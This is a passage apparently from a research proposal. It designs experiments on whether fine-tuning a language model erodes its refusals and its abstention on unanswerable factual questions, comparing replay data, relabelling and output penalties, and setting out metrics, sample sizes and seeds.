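| 500 ordinary harmless exchanges, replayed | Whether any familiar data would do as well |
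| 500 factual questions with their original labels, replayed | Whether coverage is enough |
| The same questions, relabelled as the model learns | Whether outdated targets cause failures |
| An output penalty on the task data | Whether one general penalty can protect everything |

About half of the factual questions should be ones the model can answer, so that always abstaining isn't a good strategy. For the same reason, the refusals should be mixed with some helpful answers to harmless requests.

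The coverage explanation predicts that factual questions will protect abstention much better than refusals do. If refusals protect it partly, and better than ordinary exchanges, that would suggest refusal and abstention share a component. If ordinary exchanges protect it as well as refusals do, the benefit comes from limiting change in general. The targets explanation predicts that relabelling will help most when training teaches the answers to many of the stored questions. A proper test would vary that number.

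Researchers could test the effect of token position separately by fine-tuning two models with Qi and colleagues' loss function, which limits how much training changes a model's token predictions. They would apply the limit to the first five tokens of each training answer in one model and to five later tokens in the other, then record where the first false claim appears in long answers. If position matters, limiting the early tokens should preserve refusals and abstentions at the start of an answer but do little for the accuracy of facts stated later.

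Researchers would need to test every model for attack success rate, over-refusal, accuracy, and abstention on both answerable and unanswerable questions. They would also have to repeat the SLiCK sorting after training. For calibration, they should report ECE, the Brier score and AUROC, using both token probabilities and stated confidence. They should report the results separately for old facts, new facts and questions unrelated to the training data, because underconfidence on new facts could cancel out overconfidence elsewhere in an average.

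An experiment would need about 1,600 questions of each kind to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a 5-point change from an abstention rate of 50%. Asking every model the same questions would reduce that number. Using at least three random seeds per condition would help separate the effects from ordinary variation between runs.

An easier first step would be to rerun Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's published code and add SelfAware and a set of factual questions to the tests. Their tasks probably teach the model few new facts, so a small effect there wouldn't rule out a larger one from training on a firm's support transcripts.
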